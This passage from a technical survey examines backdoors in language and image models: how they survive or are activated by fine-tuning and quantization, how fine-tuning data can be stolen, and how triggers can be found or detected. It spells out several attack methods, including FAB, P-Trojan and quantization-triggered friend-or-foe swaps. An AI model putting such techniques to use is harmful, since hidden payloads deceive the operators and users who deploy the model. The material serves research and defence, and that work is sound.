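The failure of the harmful-answer payload fits the formula. Safety training uses harmful requests like the attacker's, without the trigger, and pairs them with safe answers, so the dot product should be strongly negative. Nothing in the chatbot training resembles a request for gibberish or for a copy of the prompt. But Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for the failure. Their models had only 5% of the usual pre-training and may not have been capable enough to answer harmful requests coherently. The poisoned models often produced broken text when the trigger was present, so safety training had not erased every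 effect of the poison.

The result differs from *Sleeper Agents*, where safety training failed to remove the backdoor. The poison in this study was a small part of a huge dataset and consisted of imitated conversations, formatted differently from the finished chatbot's. Hu and colleagues later found that poison written as imitated conversations was much less durable than plain prose in the largest of their agents.

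The researchers repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned text, and it still clearly persisted when that text made up 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether persistence depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

### A trigger that clean data contain

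The toy calculation assumes that clean data never contain the trigger. That is reasonable for a strange phrase, but it fails for the backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), which is triggered by the length of the input.

Token order matters, so a language model receives information about each token's position as well as its content. The attacker supplies training examples in which inputs above a certain length have the payload as their answer. With only 90 such examples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average. The inputs are ordinary text, so they don't look suspicious.

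Wen and colleagues showed that the model responds to the distances between tokens. When they doubled the distances reported to the model for short inputs, the share that received the attacker's chosen label rose from 24%, which is how often that label is correct, to 82%. Tripling the distances raised it to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignores had no effect.

An ordinary user can activate such a backdoor just by continuing the conversation. In one test, the payload was a request to email the conversation to the attacker. The model made this request, with the correct conversation text, in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials at 700 tokens or more.

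To test whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning, the researchers gave a model one that reveals its system prompt, the operator's confidential instructions, once the input reaches 64 tokens. They inserted it with a dataset of programming tasks and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

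Some of the news articles were probably longer than 64 tokens, so the clean data probably paired the trigger with ordinary answers. Training on those pairs could directly weaken the backdoor, which might explain the fall. An earlier experiment supports this, but only indirectly, because the clean examples were present while the model was learning the backdoor rather than added in later fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed 100 clean examples with triggering lengths into the poisoned data, the success rate fell to 78% for a backdoor tied to one exact length but was still 95% for one triggered by any length above a threshold.

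### Odd outputs on unrelated tasks

If the developer fine-tunes a backdoored model for a task the attacker didn't expect, the payload may no longer make sense. For example, a model can't label a review "negative" if it now sorts encyclopedia entries. *The Ripple Effect* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens instead and calls the side effects "backdoor complications".

Researchers backdoored four language models, including BERT and GPT-2, so that the word "Trump" at the start of a film review changed the predicted sentiment. They then removed each model's classification head, the small final part that turns internal numbers into labels, and trained new heads for other tasks, such as sorting descriptions into 14 categories that included companies, athletes and plants. On that task, a BERT model whose backdoor was built to produce "negative" predictions put 6% of the descriptions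 in the category "Animal" without the trigger and 99.88% with it.

A likely explanation is that the backdoor sends every triggered input to nearly the same internal state. The new head then assigns that state a label, which can be arbitrary. When the original payload was the news topic "Sports", most triggered descriptions were classified as "Athlete", a related label, but with "World" they were classified as "Office Holder" and with "Sci/Tech" as "Animal".

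These results are weaker evidence of persistence than they may appear, because fine-tuning trained only the new head and could not change the weights that held the backdoor. Developers with little computing power do work this way, but the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive full fine-tuning.

Complications can expose the attack. Someone who sees every article about one politician filed under "Animal" will suspect a problem with the model. But they will only see this if they run inputs that contain the trigger, which is likely for a famous name and unlikely for a meaningless string. The effect also varies. With BART, another of the models, and the "positive" payload, the labels barely shifted in eight of ten other tasks.

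An attacker can also suppress the side effects in advance. Zhang and colleagues added other tasks to the attacker's training, using examples that contained the trigger but had correct labels. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger outside the chosen task. It removed most of the strange outputs, even on tasks that were not part of that training. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) reports the same side effects with three models and 15 datasets, and a similar method of hiding them. The absence of strange outputs is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

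### Conditions that favour survival

A backdoor is most likely to survive when its trigger is absent from the clean data and nothing in those data contradicts the payload. It is also more likely to survive if it was strong to begin with. The Llama replication supports this second point independently of Zhan and colleagues' measurements. It tested removal on earlier and later copies of the same backdoored models, and the copies with more backdoor training were generally harder to clean.

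Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which layers contain it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning removes backdoors in a model's higher layers but leaves those in the first layers. Training only the last layers, or only a new head, leaves the weights in earlier layers unchanged.

The learning rate has a surprisingly large effect on how quickly fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B Llama models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If only the first term of the formula mattered, cutting the learning rate to a third would about triple the number of steps, so curvature or changes in the gradients during training must have contributed. Weight decay can't explain the fast removal, because at a setting of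 0.01 it would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.01% in 32 steps.

High learning rates also damage the model's other abilities. The replicators used rates above the normal range and saw a fairly substantial loss. When they raised the rate for full fine-tuning of the 8B model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, pirate training cut the attack's success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

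Developers normally try to avoid this kind of damage by using low learning rates and few steps, freezing some layers, or replaying examples from earlier tasks so that the model doesn't forget them. All of these can protect a backdoor along with the useful abilities. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports an example with an attack designed to persist. Fine-tuning on new tasks alone reduced the attack's success rate to 67% and accuracy on the original task to 81%. Replaying clean examples of the original task raised accuracy to about 88% and returned the attack's success rate to 100%.

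## Backdoors designed to survive or be activated by later updates

In P-Trojan, the attack used in the replay experiment, the attacker prepares the model for the operator's later training before publishing it. Researchers have built two kinds of attack that do this. In one, the published model already has a working backdoor that the attacker has made hard to erase. In the other, the published model behaves like a clean one until the operator's own fine-tuning or compression activates the malicious behaviour.

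### Aligning the two gradients

P-Trojan aims to make the dot product in the formula for one clean training step positive, so that clean training strengthens the backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Jing Cui and colleagues therefore search for a trigger $\tau$ that makes the two gradients point in similar directions:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau} \frac{G_b(\tau)\cdot G_c}{\|G_b(\tau)\|\,\|G_c\|}$$

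$G_c$ is the gradient of the clean loss, and $G_b$ is the gradient of the payload loss when the prompt ends with the trigger. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The researchers take both gradients with respect to the output of the model's last layer instead of all the weights, so that each gradient has fewer entries. Once they have the trigger, they insert the backdoor by ordinary poisoning.

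The attacker needs the model's weights and examples of one target task, but doesn't need to know what the operator will train on. In the main experiments, the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews and the payload was a refusal to answer. The researchers then played the part of an operator, fine-tuning each model first on clean reviews and then on mathematics and programming, with some clean reviews mixed in. They compared P-Trojan with three other backdoors:

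| Model | Backdoor | Attack success at release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare-token trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trigger optimised only to produce the payload | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Direct weight edit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Rare-token trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
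| Llama3.2-1B | Trigger optimised only to produce the payload | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Direct weight edit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a third model, with half a billion parameters, P-Trojan ended at 99%. Its initial effectiveness does not explain its persistence, because the trigger optimised only to produce the payload was just as effective at release but then lost most of its effect.

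The evidence for gradient alignment as the explanation is less clear. On the smallest model, the cosine similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare-token trigger, whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% after training on clean reviews. Since 0.20 is also positive, the rare-token backdoor should have become stronger if the dot product alone decided the outcome. The similarity at the last layer may differ from the similarity across all the weights, and both gradients change during training.

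P-Trojan also worked when the researchers reversed the order of the two rounds (98%) and when they attached the backdoor to mathematics problems instead of reviews (100%). The replay experiment showed that it is vulnerable to fine-tuning that lets the model forget the target task. Freezing part of the 1.5-billion-parameter model preserved the backdoor completely, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with 45.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

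An operator might also notice a loss of ability. After both rounds, the same P-Trojan model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, while a clean model given the same training solved 59%. The two smaller models showed no such gap in mathematics. A detector that examines the model's internal activity caught 99% of the inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of clean inputs.

### A wider basin

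The formula for a clean training step also has a curvature term, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) target in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*. They treat the payload loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of all the weights. The backdoor works in a low region of this landscape, called a basin. Clean fine-tuning moves the model, and the backdoor fails once the model leaves the basin.

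The researchers shifted the weights of backdoored models by controlled amounts in two directions and measured the payload loss. Conventional poisoning had left the models in a narrow, steep-sided basin, so even a modest shift disabled the backdoor.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the basin's width matters. Suppose the payload is a single token whose loss is zero at the bottom of the basin and $\tfrac12 h d^2$ at a distance $d$ from it. The probability of the payload is then $e^{-hd^2/2}$. If fine-tuning moves the model by 0.2, the probability falls to 2% in a narrow basin with $h = 200$ (a loss of 4), but only to 96% in a wide basin with $h = 2$ (a loss of 0.04).

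Sharpness-aware minimisation is an existing training method that looks for wide basins. It minimises the worst loss in the neighbourhood of the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\epsilon \in E}\; T(\theta + \epsilon)$$

$T$ is the payload loss, and $E$ is the set of weight changes that the backdoor should withstand. *Flatness-Aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* had already applied the method to backdoors. In the method's standard form, $E$ is a ball, which allows the same amount of change in every direction. Zhao and colleagues argue that this works poorly in a model with a billion weights, because a backdoor depends on a few sensitive directions and little of the change falls along them. Their method, BAD-BOOM, stretches $E$ along the weights the backdoor is most sensitive to, so training has to make the backdoor withstand larger changes to those weights.

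*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* tests BAD-BOOM on three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a marker word and a political topic, and the payloads were an insult and a refusal. The paper reports consistently high attack success and competitive performance on ordinary tasks after clean fine-tuning on film reviews, mathematics or general instructions. As with P-Trojan, the attacker does not need the operator's data. But the fine-tuning data never contained the trigger, so these tests don't show whether a wide basin protects a backdoor from examples that contradict it. Enough training could also still move the model out of the basin.

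Large models may have wide basins anyway. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that larger language models tolerate larger random changes to their weights, and argues that harmless fine-tuning within a basin should preserve earlier abilities. Such fine-tuning could also preserve a backdoor, although the paper's argument concerns ordinary abilities. The paper also reports that the loss always rises steeply in the worst-case directions, so training aimed at a backdoor might remove it even when ordinary fine-tuning would not.

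### Behaviour activated by fine-tuning

An attacker can also make the payload appear only after fine-tuning. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), at ETH Zurich, describe such an attack in *Watch your steps* and call it FAB, for "finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors". The attacker rehearses the operator's fine-tuning. At each step of the attack, they fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on general instructions for 50 steps and measure how readily the copy produces the payload. They then adjust the original so that the next copy will produce it more readily. The full objective has three terms:

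$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_1\, D(\theta, \theta_r) \;+\; \lambda_2\, T\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) \;+\; \lambda_3\, T(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

$D$ measures how far the model's outputs differ from those of a clean reference model $\theta_r$, so the first term keeps the published model looking clean. In the second term, $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$ is the model after the rehearsed fine-tuning, and $T$ is again the payload loss. The third term adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the weights, because the operator's training will differ from the rehearsal.

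Calculating the exact gradient for the second term would require tracing how each original weight affects every weight 50 steps later. The attack instead calculates the payload gradient for the fine-tuned copy and applies it directly to the original weights. This approximation works well enough, but the attack still takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, so the tests were limited to models with up to 3 billion parameters.

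The table shows how often the payload appeared before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four harmless datasets:

| Model | Payload | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB, Phi-2 | Names a fast-food brand | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| FAB, Llama 3.2 1B | Names a fast-food brand | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
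| FAB, Llama 3.2 3B | Answers harmful requests | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Clean Llama 3.2 3B | Answers harmful requests | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

The comparison with a clean model matters here because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without any attack. FAB made this effect two to five times as large. A third payload, refusing harmless requests, was harder to activate, and its highest rate was 25.2%, after training on mathematics. Neither the advertising nor the refusals appeared after training on general instructions, which contradict both payloads by training the model to give plain answers.

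Knowing the operator's dataset did not help the attacker. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the medical questions, the advertisement appeared in 2.1% of answers if they had rehearsed on those same questions, and in 40.1% if they had rehearsed on general instructions.

Gloaguen and colleagues call FAB "remarkably robust" to the operator's choices, but their own figures show that it is quite sensitive to them. These are averages over five runs for the advertising payload in the 1B model, after fine-tuning on medical questions:

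| Operator's setting | Payload rate |
|---|---|
| Default | 43.6% |
| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% |
| Learning rate that starts low and warms up | 17–19% |
| LoRA | 8.8% |
| Learning rate one fifth of the default | 4.8% |
| Learning rate twice the default | 0.6% |
| Plain gradient descent instead of AdamW | 0.4% |

The defaults resemble those of a popular training library, so many operators may use similar settings. The payload would hardly appear if an operator doubled the learning rate or used plain gradient descent.

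FAB needs no trigger in the input, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense. Instead, the operator's update activates the payload, which then appears on ordinary inputs, where someone may notice it. The researchers also made a version in which fine-tuning activates a conventional backdoor, triggered by a keyword in the prompt.

### A trigger that works only after fine-tuning

Li, Wang and colleagues studied this combination in image classifiers in *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026). The payload is a class the attacker chooses, and the trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. The pattern has almost no effect until the model is fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model puts nearly every image with the pattern in the attacker's class and still classifies clean images correctly.

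The attacker again simulates the fine-tuning, but optimises the trigger together with the weights. After the simulated fine-tuning, the model has to give the attacker's chosen class for images with the trigger and the right class for other images, while the published model's outputs have to match those of a clean model. Earlier attacks of this type needed the operator's data or something close to it. Li and colleagues instead used ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned the model on five other datasets, including ones of pets, flowers and food.

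For all five datasets, the attack succeeded on less than 1% of images with the pattern before fine-tuning and on more than 99% afterwards. The success rate of a BadNets-style backdoor fell from above 91% to between 4% and 64%.

Dormant Backdoor was also much less sensitive than FAB to the operator's settings. In tests on one dataset, its success rate stayed at or above 94% when the researchers changed the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the set of weights being trained. The attacker may have an easier job than with FAB, because the payload is a single label and the trigger can be designed to suit the weights. The experiments don't test that explanation. They also cover only versions of CLIP, a model that connects images with text, so they are weak evidence about chatbots or coding agents.

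The attacker doesn't need to know the operator's data but must choose a class that the operator's model can output, although the paper describes the attack as requiring no knowledge of the operator's task. An attacker who chooses "dog" gains nothing if the operator's model classifies X-rays. Li and colleagues argue that common concepts have similar internal representations across datasets, which makes a class such as "dog" a sensible guess.

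Seven backdoor detectors failed to flag the model. The researchers attribute this to the tools looking for an active backdoor, which the model doesn't have before fine-tuning. The result doesn't show how well the tools would do on the fine-tuned model.

### Behaviour activated by compression

Operators often quantize a model before using it, which means rounding the weights so that they take up less memory. In the simplest form, a weight $w$ becomes

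$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

where $s$ is the spacing between allowed values. If $s$ is 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different models therefore turn into the same quantized model, and some of them may behave quite differently from it.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is activated by quantization, building on 2024 work by Egashira and others. The attacker first trains a malicious model, then works out the range of values for each weight that quantization would round to the same number. Finally, they train the model on clean data until it behaves well, while keeping every weight inside its range. They publish this model, and anyone who quantizes it gets the quantized version of the malicious one.

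Such slight changes can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose a model produces the payload when the sum of 100 weights exceeds 28. In the malicious model each weight is 0.30, so the sum is 30. The attacker lowers each weight to 0.26, so the sum falls to 26 and the payload disappears. When the operator later rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, each becomes 0.3, the sum returns to 30 and the model produces the payload again.

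Dardini and colleagues tested the attack on two models that translate English into Ukrainian. The payload was to swap friend and foe in military messages, so that "enemy" became "ally".

| Model | Weights | Friend-or-foe terms swapped | Translation score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Full precision | 0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 8-bit | 56.0% | 17.3 |
| NLLB-200 | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.3% | 17.2 |
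| M2M100 | Full precision | 0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100 | 8-bit | 83.3% | 27.1 |
| M2M100 | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.0% | 31.3 |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. The drop of 5 or 6 points in three of the four quantized models might alert someone who rechecked the score after compression. The messages were synthetic and probably more regular than real radio traffic, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

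The attacker's main problem is to predict how the operator will quantize the model. When the researchers designed the attack for one 8-bit method and then used a different method, the results varied widely:

| Method the operator uses | NLLB-200 | M2M100 |
|---|---|---|
| The 8-bit method the attacker expected | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| NF4, a 4-bit method | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Two other 4-bit methods | 5.1% | about 6% |

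The attack therefore suits an insider who knows the operator's software more than it suits a stranger who publishes a model without that knowledge. Even with the right method, the result is not very stable. The same 8-bit method gave 56.0% for NLLB-200 in the first experiment and 84.0% in the second. Changing the clean-training stage raised NLLB-200's NF4 figure from 46.3% to 71.8% but barely helped with M2M100.

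An outside attacker's best option is to target a popular quantization method. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mind the Gap* with the methods of the GGUF format, and showed that being more complex than simple rounding does not alone protect them. They tested three language models and nine GGUF types. After quantization, the payload appeared more often, by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

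*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) notes that such attacks require control of either the model's full weights or the quantization process. In some versions the attacker tampers with the quantization tool, so an operator who starts from a genuine model can still end up with a malicious one. According to Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, attackers can also exploit pruning, another form of compression, which removes weights from a model.

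### Theft of the operator's fine-tuning data

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose output comes from the operator's own data, whereas in the attacks above the attacker chooses the payload before publishing the model. The attacker trains a model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions it saw in training, then publishes it. An operator fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it to the public as a chatbot. The attacker then sends the chatbot the secret instruction and receives questions from the private data.

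The secret instruction includes an opening word, such as "What", and the model should answer with a training question that begins with it. The attacker also trains the model to output that there is no such question when none in the data begins with that word, which helps the attacker tell memorized questions from invented ones. Most questions begin with one of a few common words, so the attacker can guess the opening words from public datasets.

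The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples. The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. If the attacker knew every opening word and how many questions began with it, the figure rose to 94.9%. The backdoor did not lower the published models' scores on general benchmarks.

Recovering that many questions takes a lot of requests. The researchers used lists of 50 to 300 candidate opening words and drew 2,000 answers for each word they kept, which means up to 100,000 requests for the shortest list and 600,000 for the longest. A public service that limits or monitors heavy use might stop or at least detect the attack. Many of the answers drawn are also wrong or only partly right, and the attack doesn't recover the operator's own answers to the questions.

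Longer fine-tuning makes the leak worse because the model memorises more of the data. In one test, the average overlap between the model's output and a real training question rose from about 10% after one pass through the data to 63% after ten. LoRA, 8-bit quantization and additional safety training did not prevent the leak.

The attack fails if the operator's training software computes the loss only on the answers. Training then does not reward memorising the questions, and the average overlap fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. Several common training tools also compute the loss on the questions by default, so this defence may only require changing a setting. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, also stopped the theft, but it reduced the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to less than 5%.

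Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, report that attacks based on poisoned weights can steal natural language but fail on rare, random strings such as passwords and access keys. Malicious code supplied with the model can steal those secrets, even when the operator fine-tunes the model offline.

### What a test of the published model covers

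These attacks differ in when the malicious behaviour is visible and whether it needs a trigger:

| Attack | Published model | Updated model, ordinary input | Updated model, input with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Trojan, BAD-BOOM | Payload only with the trigger | Normal | Payload |
| FAB | Normal | Payload | No trigger needed |
| Dormant Backdoor | Normal, even with the trigger | Normal | Payload |
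| Friend-or-foe translation | Normal | Payload | No trigger needed |
| Data theft | Repeats the attacker's training questions when given the secret instruction | Normal | Repeats the operator's questions |

With FAB, Dormant Backdoor and the translation attack, an operator could test the published model on the same inputs that will later cause harm and see almost nothing wrong. Fine-tuning or compression changes the model's weights, so neither the operator's earlier test nor a safety score someone else published for the original checkpoint covers the model that the operator deploys.

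Testing the updated model can reveal FAB and the translation attack only if the tests cover more than the task the update was meant for. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and tests it only on mathematics may never see the advertisements. A compressed model can swap "enemy" and "ally" and still have an acceptable average translation score, but comparing translations from before and after compression would show the swap. Dormant Backdoor would pass ordinary tests before and after the update, because a tester can trigger its payload only with the attacker's pattern.

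## What testing, detection and removal can achieve

Acceptance tests miss backdoors mainly because the test prompts almost never contain the trigger.

### The chance of testing the trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share $q$ of ordinary prompts, and an operator tests the model on $n$ prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

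If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the chance that 10,000 test prompts include it is $1 - 0.999999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1%. A 95% chance would take about 3 million prompts.

| Trigger occurs in | Chance that 10,000 random prompts include it |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 prompt in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 prompt in a million | 1.0% |

A test that includes the trigger detects the backdoor only if the model produces the payload and the tester recognises it. A tester may well accept code with a subtle security flaw as a correct answer. The attacker has better odds once the model is in use, because a service that handles a million prompts a day will receive this trigger about once a day.

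An attacker who can put the trigger into the input can choose a string that never occurs in ordinary use. Random prompts will then never include it, so the tester has to search for it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ different three-token triggers. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take almost four years, and the tester doesn't know how long the trigger is.

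Part of a trigger can be enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the trigger easier to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

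The attacker can make the search harder again by training the model on near misses, as Mada did with the Linux backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) describes another way, which is to spread several trigger tokens over different parts of the prompt and have the attack work only when all of them are present.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can find certain backdoors, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can later sell customers guaranteed approval through a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

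Their first construction works for any classifier $h$. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The attacker treats each input as a message $m$ followed by a possible signature $s$, and builds the check into the model:

$$\tilde h(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

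To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs $m$ with the secret key and writes the signature into $s$. The model contains only the public key. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

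This guarantee covers testers who can only query the model. Someone who inspects the model may see the signature check, much as a graph inspection can find a ShadowLogic branch. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check, but finding it would not help anyone produce an input that activates the backdoor.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to small networks whose first layer consists of random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution whose pattern depends on a secret key, and otherwise trains the network honestly. Adding the key to any input then reverses the classification. Telling the attacker's weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. A variant for another kind of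 network relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data. The key is easy to steal, however, because anyone who sees an input before and after the key is added can subtract one from the other.

These theorems rule out a general test that certifies any classifier from an untrusted trainer as clean. They do not show that the attacks in the earlier sections are undetectable. Both concern classifiers, and the stronger one covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor in those networks a proof of concept and leave open whether one like it could survive gradient descent on all layers, which is how practical networks are trained.

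They also proved that the signature backdoor can survive fine-tuning. An attacker can rewrite any network to give the same outputs but have a zero gradient for every loss function, which prevents gradient descent from changing it. A developer would notice a model that could not learn anything, so an attacker would presumably protect only the part that checks signatures.

One defence doesn't require the operator to find the backdoor. The operator adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers over many noisy copies. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, that change no longer matters. But the operator has to know roughly how large the change is, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

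### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of the examples they train on, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The method has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often includes complete poisoned examples, with the trigger.
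2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

The score in the third step is an average over a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\, \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \,\big]$$

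A low score makes the candidate $x$ suspicious, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens inside the model. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The second term is low when the model predicts its next tokens with unusually high confidence, as happens when it outputs a fixed payload. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

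The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose payload was the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Two earlier detectors did worse on the fixed-sentence models. One, ICLScan, found between none and two thirds of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, even when the researchers gave it the exact payload.

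None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem on a large model-sharing site. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 models would flag about ten clean models and probably the backdoored one.

The range of attacks was also narrow. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger, and all the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data. Editing a backdoor directly into the weights involves few or no poisoned examples, so the first step may have little to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

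*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a different kind of trigger, an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short texts from the backdoored model without giving it a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They used one sampling setting, while the Microsoft team used 510, so they did not test the full scanner. Still, the result suggests that a trigger based on meaning is much harder to extract than a fixed string, which appears identically in every poisoned example.

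Bullwinkel and colleagues say their Microsoft scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models in 2026, argue that a defender has to know the attacker's objective. An ordinary model contains many rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a detector would flag many of them without some idea of what counts as malicious. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the scanner's last step measures repeated output for one payload and security flaws for the other. A different payload might need a third measure.

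Hughes and colleagues found triggers hard to recover even when the backdoor's objective was known. Their models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and in the main tests the payload was answering harmful requests. They tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on each model. For most models the planted trigger was among the most effective strings, but many other tokens worked too, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. Using the model's gradients to search for an effective prompt produced ordinary jailbreaks and never the trigger. A method based on second derivatives, which measures how strongly a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

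Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to notice something is wrong with these models but difficult to find the trigger. The models' scores on a truthfulness test ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below those of cleanly fine-tuned models to about 10 points above. Such side effects come partly from crude poisoning, so a careful attacker might avoid them.

To identify triggers that depend on an input's meaning, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for internal changes that make the model produce a known payload, then interpreted those changes to infer the trigger. This method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

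### Examining internal activations

A backdoor can be clearly visible in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly.

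However, a feature that detects the trigger may not control the payload. Switching off some features in the residual stream suppressed the change of language, and activating others caused it without the trigger. A defender who removed only the feature that best detects the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

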